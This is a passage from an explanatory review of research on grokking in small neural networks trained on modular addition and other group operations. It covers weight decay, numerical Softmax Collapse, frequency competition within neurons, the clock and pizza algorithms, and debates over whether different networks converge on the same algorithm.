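Liu and colleagues argued in *Omnigrok* that networks generalise only when their weight norm falls into a suitable range, which would explain this pattern. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on a two-layer network for modular addition in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Without interference, their networks did generalise at a nearly constant norm. For modulus 59, the norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the table.

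They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The networks generalised at every norm tried, so no particular value is necessary, but the time required grew exponentially with the norm. A norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time. Rescaling the weights only once changed the time by no more than about 15%, because the norm soon drifted back.

This result counts against the idea that the norm must fall to a threshold, but it is compatible with circuit efficiency. At a fixed norm, a network can still get larger logits by replacing an inefficient circuit with an efficient one. Truong and colleagues likewise suggest that circuit formation may determine what the network learns, while the norm determines when it generalises. However, they did not intervene on the circuits. The effect also changes in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals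 so that the size of the outputs no longer depends directly on the size of the weights.

Others doubt that the norm is the important variable. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes its causal role as unclear. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compares networks with matched norms and concludes that a change in their internal representations is the more immediate signal of coming generalisation.

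### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because some networks grok without it. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step division run. Varma and colleagues call grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their account. They speculate that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly, and that this adds to the effect of weight decay.

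Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay differently. A network with weights w that stays close to its initial weights w₀ behaves almost like a linear model:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here f is the network's output for the input x, and ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output changes with each weight. In this "lazy" regime, the list stays fixed, so the network fits the data by combining features that its random initial weights provide. In the "rich" regime, the weights move far enough to change the features. Grokking can occur if the initial features can fit the training examples but do not generalise, and features that do generalise take longer to develop.

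Kumar and colleagues showed that this can happen without weight decay. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and squared error. Test loss fell long after training loss, even though the weight norm increased throughout, so neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm can have caused the delayed fall in this case.

Multiplying the network's output by a constant α also changed the delay. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the network stays lazy for longer. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and decreasing it made the delay disappear. α had the same effect with handwritten digits and with the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. However, the transformer experiment used AdamW and its usual loss, so it shows that laziness affects the delay, but not that the transformer would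 generalise without weight decay.

Their mathematical example shows why the amount of data matters. The task is to learn a quadratic function of D input numbers that depends on only one direction among them. A lazy network cannot adapt its features to that direction, so it needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. With an amount between these, the network can first fit the training examples with a solution that does not generalise, then improve once its features have turned towards the right direction.

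Large initial weights also make a network lazy. Kumar and colleagues think this is why networks with large initial weights took longer to generalise in earlier studies. *Position* (2025) accordingly treats grokking as a result of poor initialisation, and recommends smaller initial weights or larger targets to remove the delay.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse an even simpler model in which they can calculate the delay. Each input contains one weak but perfectly reliable feature, of size ε, and d features of pure noise. The model learns the noise weights quickly and the reliable feature slowly, over a time proportional to 1/ε. If there are fewer noise features than training examples, the noise cannot fit the labels exactly. The remaining error keeps strengthening the reliable feature, so delayed generalisation occurs without any weight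 decay. The final strength of the reliable feature is

θ* = max(0, 1 − λ/(εq))

where q is the share of the labels that the noise cannot explain. When λ reaches εq, decay suppresses the reliable feature completely. The smaller the feature, the less decay it takes, because its weights have to be large to have much effect.

With more noise features than examples, however, the model can fit every label using noise alone. No training error then remains to strengthen the reliable feature, and accuracy on new examples stays at chance. Most modular addition networks are closer to this case, because they have far more weights than examples. But they use a different loss that never quite reaches zero, so some gradient always remains to change the weights.

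### When softmax runs out of digits

In practice, that remaining loss can vanish for a mundane reason. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The probability of the right answer is

1/(1 + e^(−m))

where the margin m measures how far the right answer's logit exceeds the others taken together. As the margin grows, e^(−m) shrinks. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so once m exceeds 16.6, adding e^(−m) to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and so is its gradient for the right answer's logit.

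In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that after memorisation, updates increasingly just scale up the weights. This makes the network more confident without changing any answer, until rounding error stops learning. They call this numerical failure Softmax Collapse and argue that it prevents many networks without weight decay from generalising.

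Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on networks with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With 40% of the table, test accuracy stayed at chance. With more data, the networks began to generalise, then stopped when Softmax Collapse set in. The collapse came later with 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen digits. To avoid it, they used StableMax, a version of softmax that replaces the exponential with a function that grows only linearly. With StableMax, the networks grokked on 40% of the table without weight decay, while their weight norm rose substantially.

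A second change removed the delay. At each step, it deletes the part of the gradient that lies along the current weights, so the update can change their direction but not directly increase their scale. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting. Prieto and colleagues therefore think that the main role of weight decay is to counteract useless scaling of the weights. It does so gradually, so the network's confidence in its memorised answers first grows for a long time.

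They also suggest why Kumar and colleagues did not need weight decay. Squared error penalises outputs that overshoot their targets, so scaling up the weights stops helping. Networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings, which limits the scope of that result.

StableMax changes the loss function as well as the rounding, so its success might have another cause. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) tests the effect of rounding separately by keeping the standard loss and rewriting its calculation so that the tiny terms are not lost to rounding. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, networks with the standard code reached 61% test accuracy, then their loss rose suddenly and their accuracy fell to 23%. Networks with the corrected code continued to 85%. Numerical error therefore interrupted generalisation here,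 but removing it was not enough for perfect accuracy.

The sudden rise comes from how rounding interacts with the optimiser, Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. Once rounding has removed most of the gradient, that size decays towards zero. When a few examples fall back below the limit, their gradients return, and Adam divides them by a very small number and takes a huge step. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) confirms that using 64-bit arithmetic for the final loss calculation alone removes these spikes. Many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks grokked without such spikes, although some researchers had proposed that they cause grokking.

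The correction matters less with weight decay, though on addition modulo 31 it still raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100% and made networks generalise sooner. Barron and colleagues also note that Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues both used 64-bit arithmetic to reduce rounding errors. So rounding in 32-bit softmax cannot explain the delay in those two groups' experiments.

### Whether the accounts conflict

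The accounts conflict over whether weight decay is necessary, and the evidence suggests that it isn't always. Otherwise they mostly answer different questions. Circuit efficiency explains why the general solution eventually replaces the memorised one, the lazy regime may explain why it arrives late, and Softmax Collapse explains why many networks without weight decay never reach it. Varma and colleagues list the slow development of general circuits as an open puzzle in their circuit efficiency account, so the lazy regime account fills a gap in theirs.

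Some of the evidence for one account also fits another. Prieto and colleagues' modified gradient keeps the weight norm nearly constant when steps are small, so the network can increase its logits only by becoming more efficient, that is, by finding weights that produce larger logits from the same norm. They also cite proofs that, for some classes of network, ordinary gradient descent slowly maximises the margin relative to the norm even without weight decay. This would be the kind of bias that Varma and colleagues suspected, and rounding errors would stop it early. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the accounts differently. In its description, training quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one, and weight decay triggers or accelerates the drift.

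Ungrokking is the best evidence that efficiency explains something the other accounts do not. The network starts with good features and no errors on its training data, so neither a lazy start nor a numerical failure explains why it loses the general circuit. Efficiency does explain the loss if, once some examples are removed, memorising the rest is more efficient than using the general circuit. But all of this evidence comes from networks with weight decay, and nobody has established that efficiency decides the outcome without it.

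### The choice that weight decay leaves open

During cleanup, the third phase of training, the network becomes much more concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is low when all frequencies are equally strong and high when a few dominate. In all five of their networks, it rose slowly through the first two phases and quickly during cleanup. Weight decay thus helps explain why the final structure is so clean.

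Weight decay does not explain why frequency 14 survives and frequency 15 does not, because modular addition treats all 56 frequencies alike. If we replace every number in the finished network's inputs and outputs by its double modulo 113, the network still adds correctly, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Its weights are the same numbers in a different order, so their norm and the weight decay penalty do not change. But its key frequencies change from 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 to 9, 28, 29, 31 and 43.

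Multiplying by other numbers gives further sets with the same norm. Sets not related in this way can differ in efficiency, so weight decay may influence how many frequencies survive and how they are spaced. But it does not fix the number, since the four other seeds ended with three or four key frequencies instead of five. The choice between sets with the same norm must depend on the random training sample or the random initial weights. Varma and colleagues state that the key frequencies are typically those that were strongest at initialisation, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* traces how a single neuron settles on one of them.

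## How each neuron settles on a single frequency

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* traces how each neuron settles on a single frequency in a network simple enough to follow neuron by neuron. The network, which researchers at Yale trained on addition modulo 23, has one layer of 512 ReLU neurons and no attention. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer. For the sum a + b, the neuron adds its input weights for a and b, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by each of its output weights. The logits are the sums of these products over all the neurons.

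Each neuron starts with a random mixture of the 11 frequencies that exist for modulus 23 and ends training with only one, which its input and output weights share. Together, the trained neurons cover all 11 frequencies, so the selection happens within each neuron.

For each frequency k, the starting mixture contains an input wave u cos(wa + φ) and an output wave v cos(wc + ψ), where w = 2πk/23, u and v are the amplitudes, and φ and ψ are the phases. Gradient descent changes u, v, φ and ψ smoothly.

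### Why a small lead grows

To make the training process solvable, the Yale researchers replaced ReLU with squaring and assumed very small starting weights. Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces several new waves, including

u² cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)

The neuron's output weight for the right answer is v cos(w(a + b) + ψ). Multiplying this weight by the neuron's activation and averaging over the whole addition table gives the neuron's average contribution to the right answer at that frequency, ½u²v cos(2φ − ψ). The contribution is largest when ψ = 2φ, because the peaks of the two waves then coincide. If 2φ and ψ differ by 180°, the neuron lowers the right answer's logit. The angle D = 2φ − ψ is called the misalignment.

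While all weights are tiny, the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/23, and gradient descent simply increases u²v cos D. Different frequencies do not affect each other, because their products average to zero over the table. Neurons do not affect each other either, since their combined output is still too small to change the probabilities. Each frequency in each neuron therefore follows its own three equations, where p is the modulus:

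du/dt ≈ 2p·uv·cos D

dv/dt ≈ p·u²·cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4v + u²/v)·sin D

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus.)

The first two equations make the waves grow when the misalignment is below 90° and shrink when it is above. The third moves the misalignment towards zero. This explains why the output phase ends up at double the input phase, as Yip and colleagues had measured in their network.

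Larger waves also grow by a higher percentage, because doubling both u and v quadruples the rate at which they grow. The larger wave's percentage lead therefore keeps widening. Under ordinary exponential growth, doubling a quantity only doubles the rate at which it grows, so a 10% lead between two quantities with the same percentage growth stays at 10%.

Suppose frequencies 3 and 7 start at the same size in one neuron, with misalignments of 30° and 60°. At first, frequency 3 grows 1.7 times as fast, because cos 30° is 0.87 and cos 60° is 0.5. By the time frequency 3 has doubled in size, the misalignments have fallen to about 2° and 5°, and from then on it grows faster almost entirely because it is larger. Solving the equations numerically gives the following sizes for the output waves, as multiples of their starting size.

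| Frequency 3 | Frequency 7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 80 |

According to the equations, frequency 3 becomes infinitely large after a finite time, when frequency 7 is only 12.7 times its starting size. In a real network the growth slows before then, because the equations stop applying once the predictions begin to improve. How far frequency 3 outgrows frequency 7 therefore depends on the starting weights. If both waves start at a size of 0.02, frequency 3 is about 5 times as large as frequency 7 when it reaches a size of 1. If they start at 0.001, it is 80 times as large at that point.

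The race between frequencies is often closer than this. Among 11 random phases, the smallest misalignment is 15° on average and the next smallest is 30°. If the two frequencies with these misalignments start at the same size, the winner is only about twice as large as the other after growing 50-fold, and 19 times as large after growing 1,000-fold. The outcome is all-or-nothing only in the limit of infinitely small starting weights, but in practice weight decay can remove what is left of the losing frequencies.

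Starting size matters as well as phase. In these equations, starting about 8% larger makes up for a misalignment of 60°. The Yale researchers proved that the frequency with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability, but their proof assumes that all frequencies start at the same size. In their simulations with random starting sizes, the winner typically began with a comparatively large wave and a small misalignment. They call this competition a "lottery ticket mechanism", although it involves no pruning, unlike the search for winning tickets.

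### How the neurons combine

A neuron with a single frequency is still a poor calculator. With squaring and aligned phases, its contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first wave in the brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's own phase φ and can favour wrong answers. These two cancel when added across neurons that have the same frequency and size and evenly spread phases. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° are enough, because the cosines of three evenly spaced angles add up to zero. The Yale researchers call this majority voting, since the neurons' differing errors cancel and the part they share remains. In their trained network, the phases within each frequency group are nearly evenly spread. The theory predicts this for very wide networks, where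 random starting phases are already evenly spread and alignment preserves that spread.

The factor in front of the brackets does not cancel. Multiplying it out shows that each frequency contributes

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

The last two terms peak at 2a and 2b, which are normally wrong answers. Adding all 11 frequencies turns each wave into a sharp spike, since the cosines sum to 11 at the peak and −½ everywhere else. For 3 + 8, the logits are, up to a common scale factor, 10.5 for the right answer, 4.75 for the false peaks at 6 and 16, and −1 for all other answers. Training makes the false peaks harmless by increasing that factor. Doubling these logits makes the right answer about 100,000 times as likely as either false one.

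Using every frequency also gives the lowest loss for a limited number of neurons. The Yale researchers compared hand-built networks with 128 neurons and fixed weight sizes. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

This algebra assumes squaring, but the trained network uses ReLU. To test whether the difference matters, the researchers replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x², x⁴ and |x|, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x and x³. This is because ReLU(x) equals ½x + ½|x|, and when the phases are evenly spread, the ½x parts cancel across neurons. That leaves the |x| part, which, like x², has the same value for x and −x.

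ReLU does make the waves less pure. Neurons that started with a single frequency developed traces of three and five times that frequency in their input weights, and of two and three times it in their output weights. A square wave consists of a base frequency and its odd multiples, so the traces in the input weights fit the nearly square waves that Swaroop found in trained ReLU networks.

A squaring activation is easier to analyse, but it makes the network harder to train. A few neurons with well-aligned starting phases grow so quickly that they dominate the output, and the others never grow enough to balance them.

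### When the choice happens during grokking

The Yale researchers trained most of their networks on the whole addition table, so there was no test data and no grokking. To study grokking, they trained on 75% of the table with strong weight decay (λ = 2). They describe three stages of this training.

In the first phase, which lasted about 2,200 steps, the network memorised its training data. Test accuracy reached about 70% without real generalisation, because the network adds its input weights for a and b and so cannot distinguish 3 + 8 from 8 + 3. It answered a test question correctly if the reversed sum was in the training data and failed on the rest. The network first memorised the sums that appeared in the training data in both orders, while its accuracy on the other training sums fell to zero, and then memorised those too.

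The frequencies were already competing during this stage, but because a quarter of the table was missing, each neuron ended up with a leading frequency and a lot of noise at the others. In the second stage, up to about step 10,000, gradient descent kept strengthening the leading frequencies while weight decay removed the noise, and test loss fell sharply. After that, the training loss was almost zero, so weight decay became the main influence and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

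In the Yale network, as in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the general circuit started to form before test accuracy jumped. But the Yale network's weight norm kept rising through the second stage instead of falling.

### Competition across the whole network

The proofs apply to a network with two layers of weights, neurons that square their inputs, very small starting weights and the whole addition table as training data. They also treat gradient descent as a continuous flow instead of a series of steps. Nanda and colleagues' transformer meets none of these conditions, and it keeps only five of its 56 frequencies. Separate competition between frequencies within each neuron does not explain why so few remain, because different neurons would settle on different frequencies and most of the 56 would remain somewhere in the network.

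In a transformer, all neurons receive their input through a shared embedding, so frequencies can also disappear from the whole network. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, using networks with an embedding of 128 numbers per symbol and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. All frequencies started with roughly similar strength in the embedding, but only three to five remained after training.

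Ding and colleagues reused each of ten starting embeddings for 50 training runs, varying the other random weights and the training samples. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. In a further test, one frequency survived almost every time when they raised its initial strength far above the average, but rarely when they lowered it far below. This shows that initial strength has a causal effect on survival.

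Initial strength does not fully determine which frequencies survive. In one experiment, two frequencies started strong and all the others started near zero. The strongest always survived, but sometimes a near-zero frequency grew and survived instead of the second strongest. A classifier that used each frequency's strength and early growth separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret, because most frequencies die out and a classifier could score well by always predicting that they will.

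Frequencies at this level also depend on each other. When Ding and colleagues isolated a single frequency, the model could not do the task. With two frequencies the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. When they fitted equations to the frequencies' strengths over time, some pairs appeared to reinforce each other and others to compete. The independent races in the Yale analysis therefore describe only part of what happens in a larger network.

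The number of neurons that take part depends on the optimiser. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 31 and measured how evenly the first hidden layer's output was spread over its 256 neurons. With Adam, the spread was equivalent to about 154 equally used neurons, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. The output was spread almost evenly when the network first fitted its training data, and became concentrated in fewer neurons during the grokking delay.

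The unused neurons were those whose gradients were small compared with weight decay. Sager and colleagues tested this by rescaling the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in the layer. The equivalent number of neurons rose to 254, while average test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Every network that grokked used the same Fourier method, whichever optimiser it was trained with. At least on this task, the method therefore varies less than the number of neurons that carry it out.

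### Why the features are waves

The growth equations describe the weights as waves from the start, so they cannot explain why waves are the natural description. A network can fit the entire addition table with weights that are not concentrated on any particular frequencies, so something other than the task must favour the wave solution.

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) attribute each neuron's single frequency to the margin, which they measure as the smallest gap in the dataset between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one. They compare networks whose weights have the same total size.

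"Feature emergence via margin maximization" proves that among networks with a squaring activation and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the maximum margin has the Fourier structure. Each neuron's input and output weights share a single frequency, and its output phase equals the sum of its two input phases. Every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Networks without this structure can also be perfectly accurate, but their margin is smaller.

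The proof uses the fact that a neuron's average margin contains, for each frequency, the product of three wave sizes, one each for a, b and the answer. The limit on the weights applies to the sum of their squares. A neuron that puts all its weight into one frequency might contribute 1 unit of margin. If it splits its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each wave shrinks by a factor of √½ and each product shrinks to 0.354. The two products add up to 0.707, which is a 29% loss.

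The same quantity appears in the growth equations. Since a wave averages to zero over all answers, ½u²v cos D measures how far the neuron raises the right answer above the average answer. The Yale researchers point out that lowering the loss is equivalent to increasing this average margin while the weights are small. The theorem therefore identifies the best solution, and the growth equations describe how training begins to move towards it.

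Neither result proves that training arrives there. Morwani and colleagues' theorem concerns the best possible network as weight decay approaches zero, not the path of gradient descent. It also measures weight size by adding up the cubes of the neurons' norms, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up squares. A squaring neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights, so the cubic measure favors neither a few large neurons nor many small ones. In experiments with this measure, squaring networks came close to the theoretical maximum margin, and nearly all the power in each neuron's input weights lay at one frequency. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, the share was around 90%.

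In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to sums of k numbers, with neurons that raise their input to the power k. The structure is the same, but the proof requires 2^(2k−2)(p − 1) neurons, so each additional number quadruples the number of neurons. For four numbers modulo 47, that is 2,944 neurons. They trained a network of that size on half of the possible sums and found single-frequency neurons spread almost evenly over the available frequencies.

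*Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from the training data instead of assuming them. If the first number is fixed at x, each second number y has the answer y + x. A table of these pairs is a shift matrix, which moves every entry x places around the circle. The leading terms of the gradient depend on the data through these matrices.

All the shifts have the same eigenvectors, meaning patterns that a shift changes only by a constant factor. For a shift of one place, such a pattern F satisfies F(y + 1) = ωF(y) for some constant ω. After p shifts the pattern returns to its starting point, so ωᵖ = 1. The solutions are exactly the whole-number waves of the discrete Fourier transform. Writing the weights in terms of these waves separates the leading part of the gradient into independent equations for each frequency.

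The same reasoning predicts a different structure for XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ. For XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the shared eigenvectors are patterns of +1 and −1 called the Hadamard basis. Networks trained on this task developed neurons that were each dominated by a single Hadamard pattern. The researchers could calculate these patterns before training, so the result is good evidence for the method.

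They also used the simplified equations to predict which frequency would win in each neuron. For addition modulo 7, they ran the equations and a real 50-neuron network from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the prediction was correct for 93% of those. Modulus 7 has only three frequencies, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The result is impressive for such a small case, but it does not show how well the equations would predict the winner among 56 frequencies.

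In this account, weight decay shrinks a whole neuron towards zero if none of its frequencies grows fast enough. However, the equations rely on small weights, and the researchers do not claim that the equations hold throughout training.

### The same pattern in other networks

An early form of this idea, unrelated to modular addition, appears in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018), which studied two-layer ReLU networks with very small starting weights. A ReLU neuron responds to some training examples and outputs zero for the rest, and only the examples it responds to push on its weights. The examples can be divided into these two groups in only finitely many ways, so before the loss changes, there are finitely many possible pushes.

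Maennel and colleagues proved that the neurons' weights first turn towards a finite set of directions, with almost no effect on the loss. The data determine these directions, whatever the size of the network. The weights then grow and the loss falls. In the limit of infinitely small starting weights and learning rate, the finished network computes one of a finite list of functions.

They demonstrated the effect by training a network with 200 neurons to pass through five points with heights of 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The network could have drawn an arbitrarily complicated curve between them. From small starting weights it usually joined the points with straight lines, and from larger ones it drew a more irregular curve.

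In the limit of infinitely small weights, if the data allow only one stable direction, every neuron turns that way and the network is no more capable than a single neuron. With small but finite weights, some neurons are still turning when the loss begins to fall, and they can turn in new directions once the remaining errors have changed.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns this sequence into a general procedure with two alternating steps. In the first step, each dormant neuron, meaning one that is still close to zero, turns towards the direction in which its output best matches the network's remaining error, while growing slowly. The first to reach a threshold size becomes active. In the second step, the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling, which leaves a new error for the dormant neurons to match. The loss stays nearly flat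 while dormant neurons turn and drops suddenly when one becomes active.

Dormant neurons mostly change direction before they grow, because growth is slower than turning by a factor equal to the neuron's size. A neuron of size 0.01, for example, turns roughly a hundred times faster than it grows. Every weight moves smoothly, but the outcome is discrete because the network gains features one at a time from a limited set.

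The definition of a feature depends on the network. In sparse regression it is a single non-zero coefficient, in a simplified transformer it is a principal component (one of the main directions in which the data vary), and in modular addition it is a frequency. Kunin and colleagues represented each number by a shifted copy of a fixed pattern, so that some frequencies could be stronger than others. Their theory predicts that squaring networks learn the strongest frequency first. The best possible match between a dormant neuron and the error grows with the cube of a frequency's strength, so halving the strength cuts the best match to one eighth. In a test with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the three frequencies in that order.

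The usual experiments give each number its own symbol, which makes all frequencies equally strong, so the theory predicts no particular order for them.

Alternating gradient flows are an approximation, and Kunin and colleagues proved that it becomes exact only for one very simple linear model. They note that real loss curves do not always show visible steps and that their method applies only to two-layer networks. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, gave the first rigorous proof of one-at-a-time learning in ReLU networks. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, training approaches a series of jumps, each adding one non-zero neuron. The researchers can calculate the order and timing of the jumps without training the network. In a test with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the calculated times.

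The proof requires all training examples to be orthogonal to one another, so no two inputs can overlap. Modular addition breaks this condition because inputs such as 3 + 8 and 3 + 9 share a number.

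## Do different networks find the same algorithm?

The universality hypothesis is the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal mechanisms. If it is true, researchers can learn about many networks by taking apart one small one. Modular-addition networks trained from different random seeds end up with different key frequencies, so each may converge on a discrete algorithm without all of them converging on the same one. The networks might share a method and differ only in the frequencies they use, or they might use different methods altogether.

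### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argue that even the method varies. They trained one-layer transformers to compute a + b modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention that always mixed a and b equally. They analysed one network of each kind closely. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, giving a the coordinates (cos(wa), sin(wa)) with w = 2πk/59 for some integer k, but they used these coordinates differently.

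The network with ordinary attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. It multiplies coordinates to add the two angles, and at each frequency its logit for the answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c))

The network with equal mixing used a method they call the pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two points, which has the coordinates

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

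A clock face shows how the midpoint between two numbers can reveal their sum. The pairs 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6, and their midpoints lie towards 3 o'clock. The pairs 7 + 11 and 8 + 10 make 18, which is also 6 on a clock, and their midpoints lie towards 9 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 6 therefore have midpoints on the line between 3 and 9, and every other sum has its own line. These lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza. To add correctly, the network only has to identify the line the midpoint is on, whichever side of the centre it falls.

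Absolute values are useful here because they ignore the side. Write t for w(a + b)/2. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates gives approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)). The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. The output weights then combine the two as in the clock, and the logit is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

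ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The drawback is that the extra factor vanishes when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones cause a similar problem.

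Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a test called distance irrelevance. It measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A network using the pizza algorithm should score low, because its logits depend on a − b. The network with equal mixing scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

Another test, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the coordinates of a and of b. In a pizza the responses are the same, because the logit depends only on the sum of the coordinates. A clock multiplies the coordinates, so the response to a change in a depends on b. The average similarity was 99% for the network with equal mixing and 33% for the other.

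They also deleted all but one of the circles from each network's embedding. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, with failures at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With three circles left, the pizza network reached 91.4% accuracy and the clock network 100%. The pizza network reached 100% only with three more circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the main ones. Each extra circle contributes −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is strongest exactly where its main circle fails.

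Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate between 0 (equal mixing) and 1 (ordinary attention) to see what moves a network from one method to the other. Networks with a low rate mostly learned the pizza method and those with a high rate mostly learned the clock method, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher rate in wider networks, and they think this is because extra width strengthens the linear layers more than the attention.

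Some networks near the boundary may use the clock algorithm at some frequencies and the pizza algorithm at others. Nanda and colleagues' original network arguably did this, since its attention heads multiplied coordinates at only two of the five key frequencies, while the neurons handled the other three.

These results cover only networks whose embeddings form nearly perfect circles. Such circles appeared in 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy, and in between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. So for most of their networks, it is still unknown whether training produced a readable algorithm.

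### Other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third. The operation must be associative, meaning that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). One element, the identity, must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S₅, whose operation is to do one rearrangement after another. The order matters in S₅, unlike in addition.

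Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In modular addition, the number a can be represented by a rotation:

ρ(a) = [cos(wa), −sin(wa); sin(wa), cos(wa)]

Multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles. An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller independent parts. For modular addition, each frequency gives one irreducible representation, so choosing key frequencies means choosing irreducible representations.

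S₅ has six irreducible representations besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation. The simplest of the six, called the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, which come from taking the 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates and removing the one direction that shuffling never changes.

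In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest when abc⁻¹ is the identity, so the right answer, c = ab, gets the highest score. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm is the same as the clock algorithm.

In the main S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. They then trained transformers and simpler networks on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found that every network fitted the description.

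The representations the networks used were less consistent. Over 50 seeds on S₅, the sign and standard representations appeared most often, three others less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the results support "weak universality", since every network's solution comes from the same family, but not "strong universality", since the solutions within that family differ between networks.

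### The coset dispute

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture on S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices, apart from the one-dimensional sign representation. Most neurons instead seemed to sort permutations into cosets.

A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in S₅ that leave the first object in place. Combining each member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. This subgroup has five cosets, one for each place where a permutation can move the first object.

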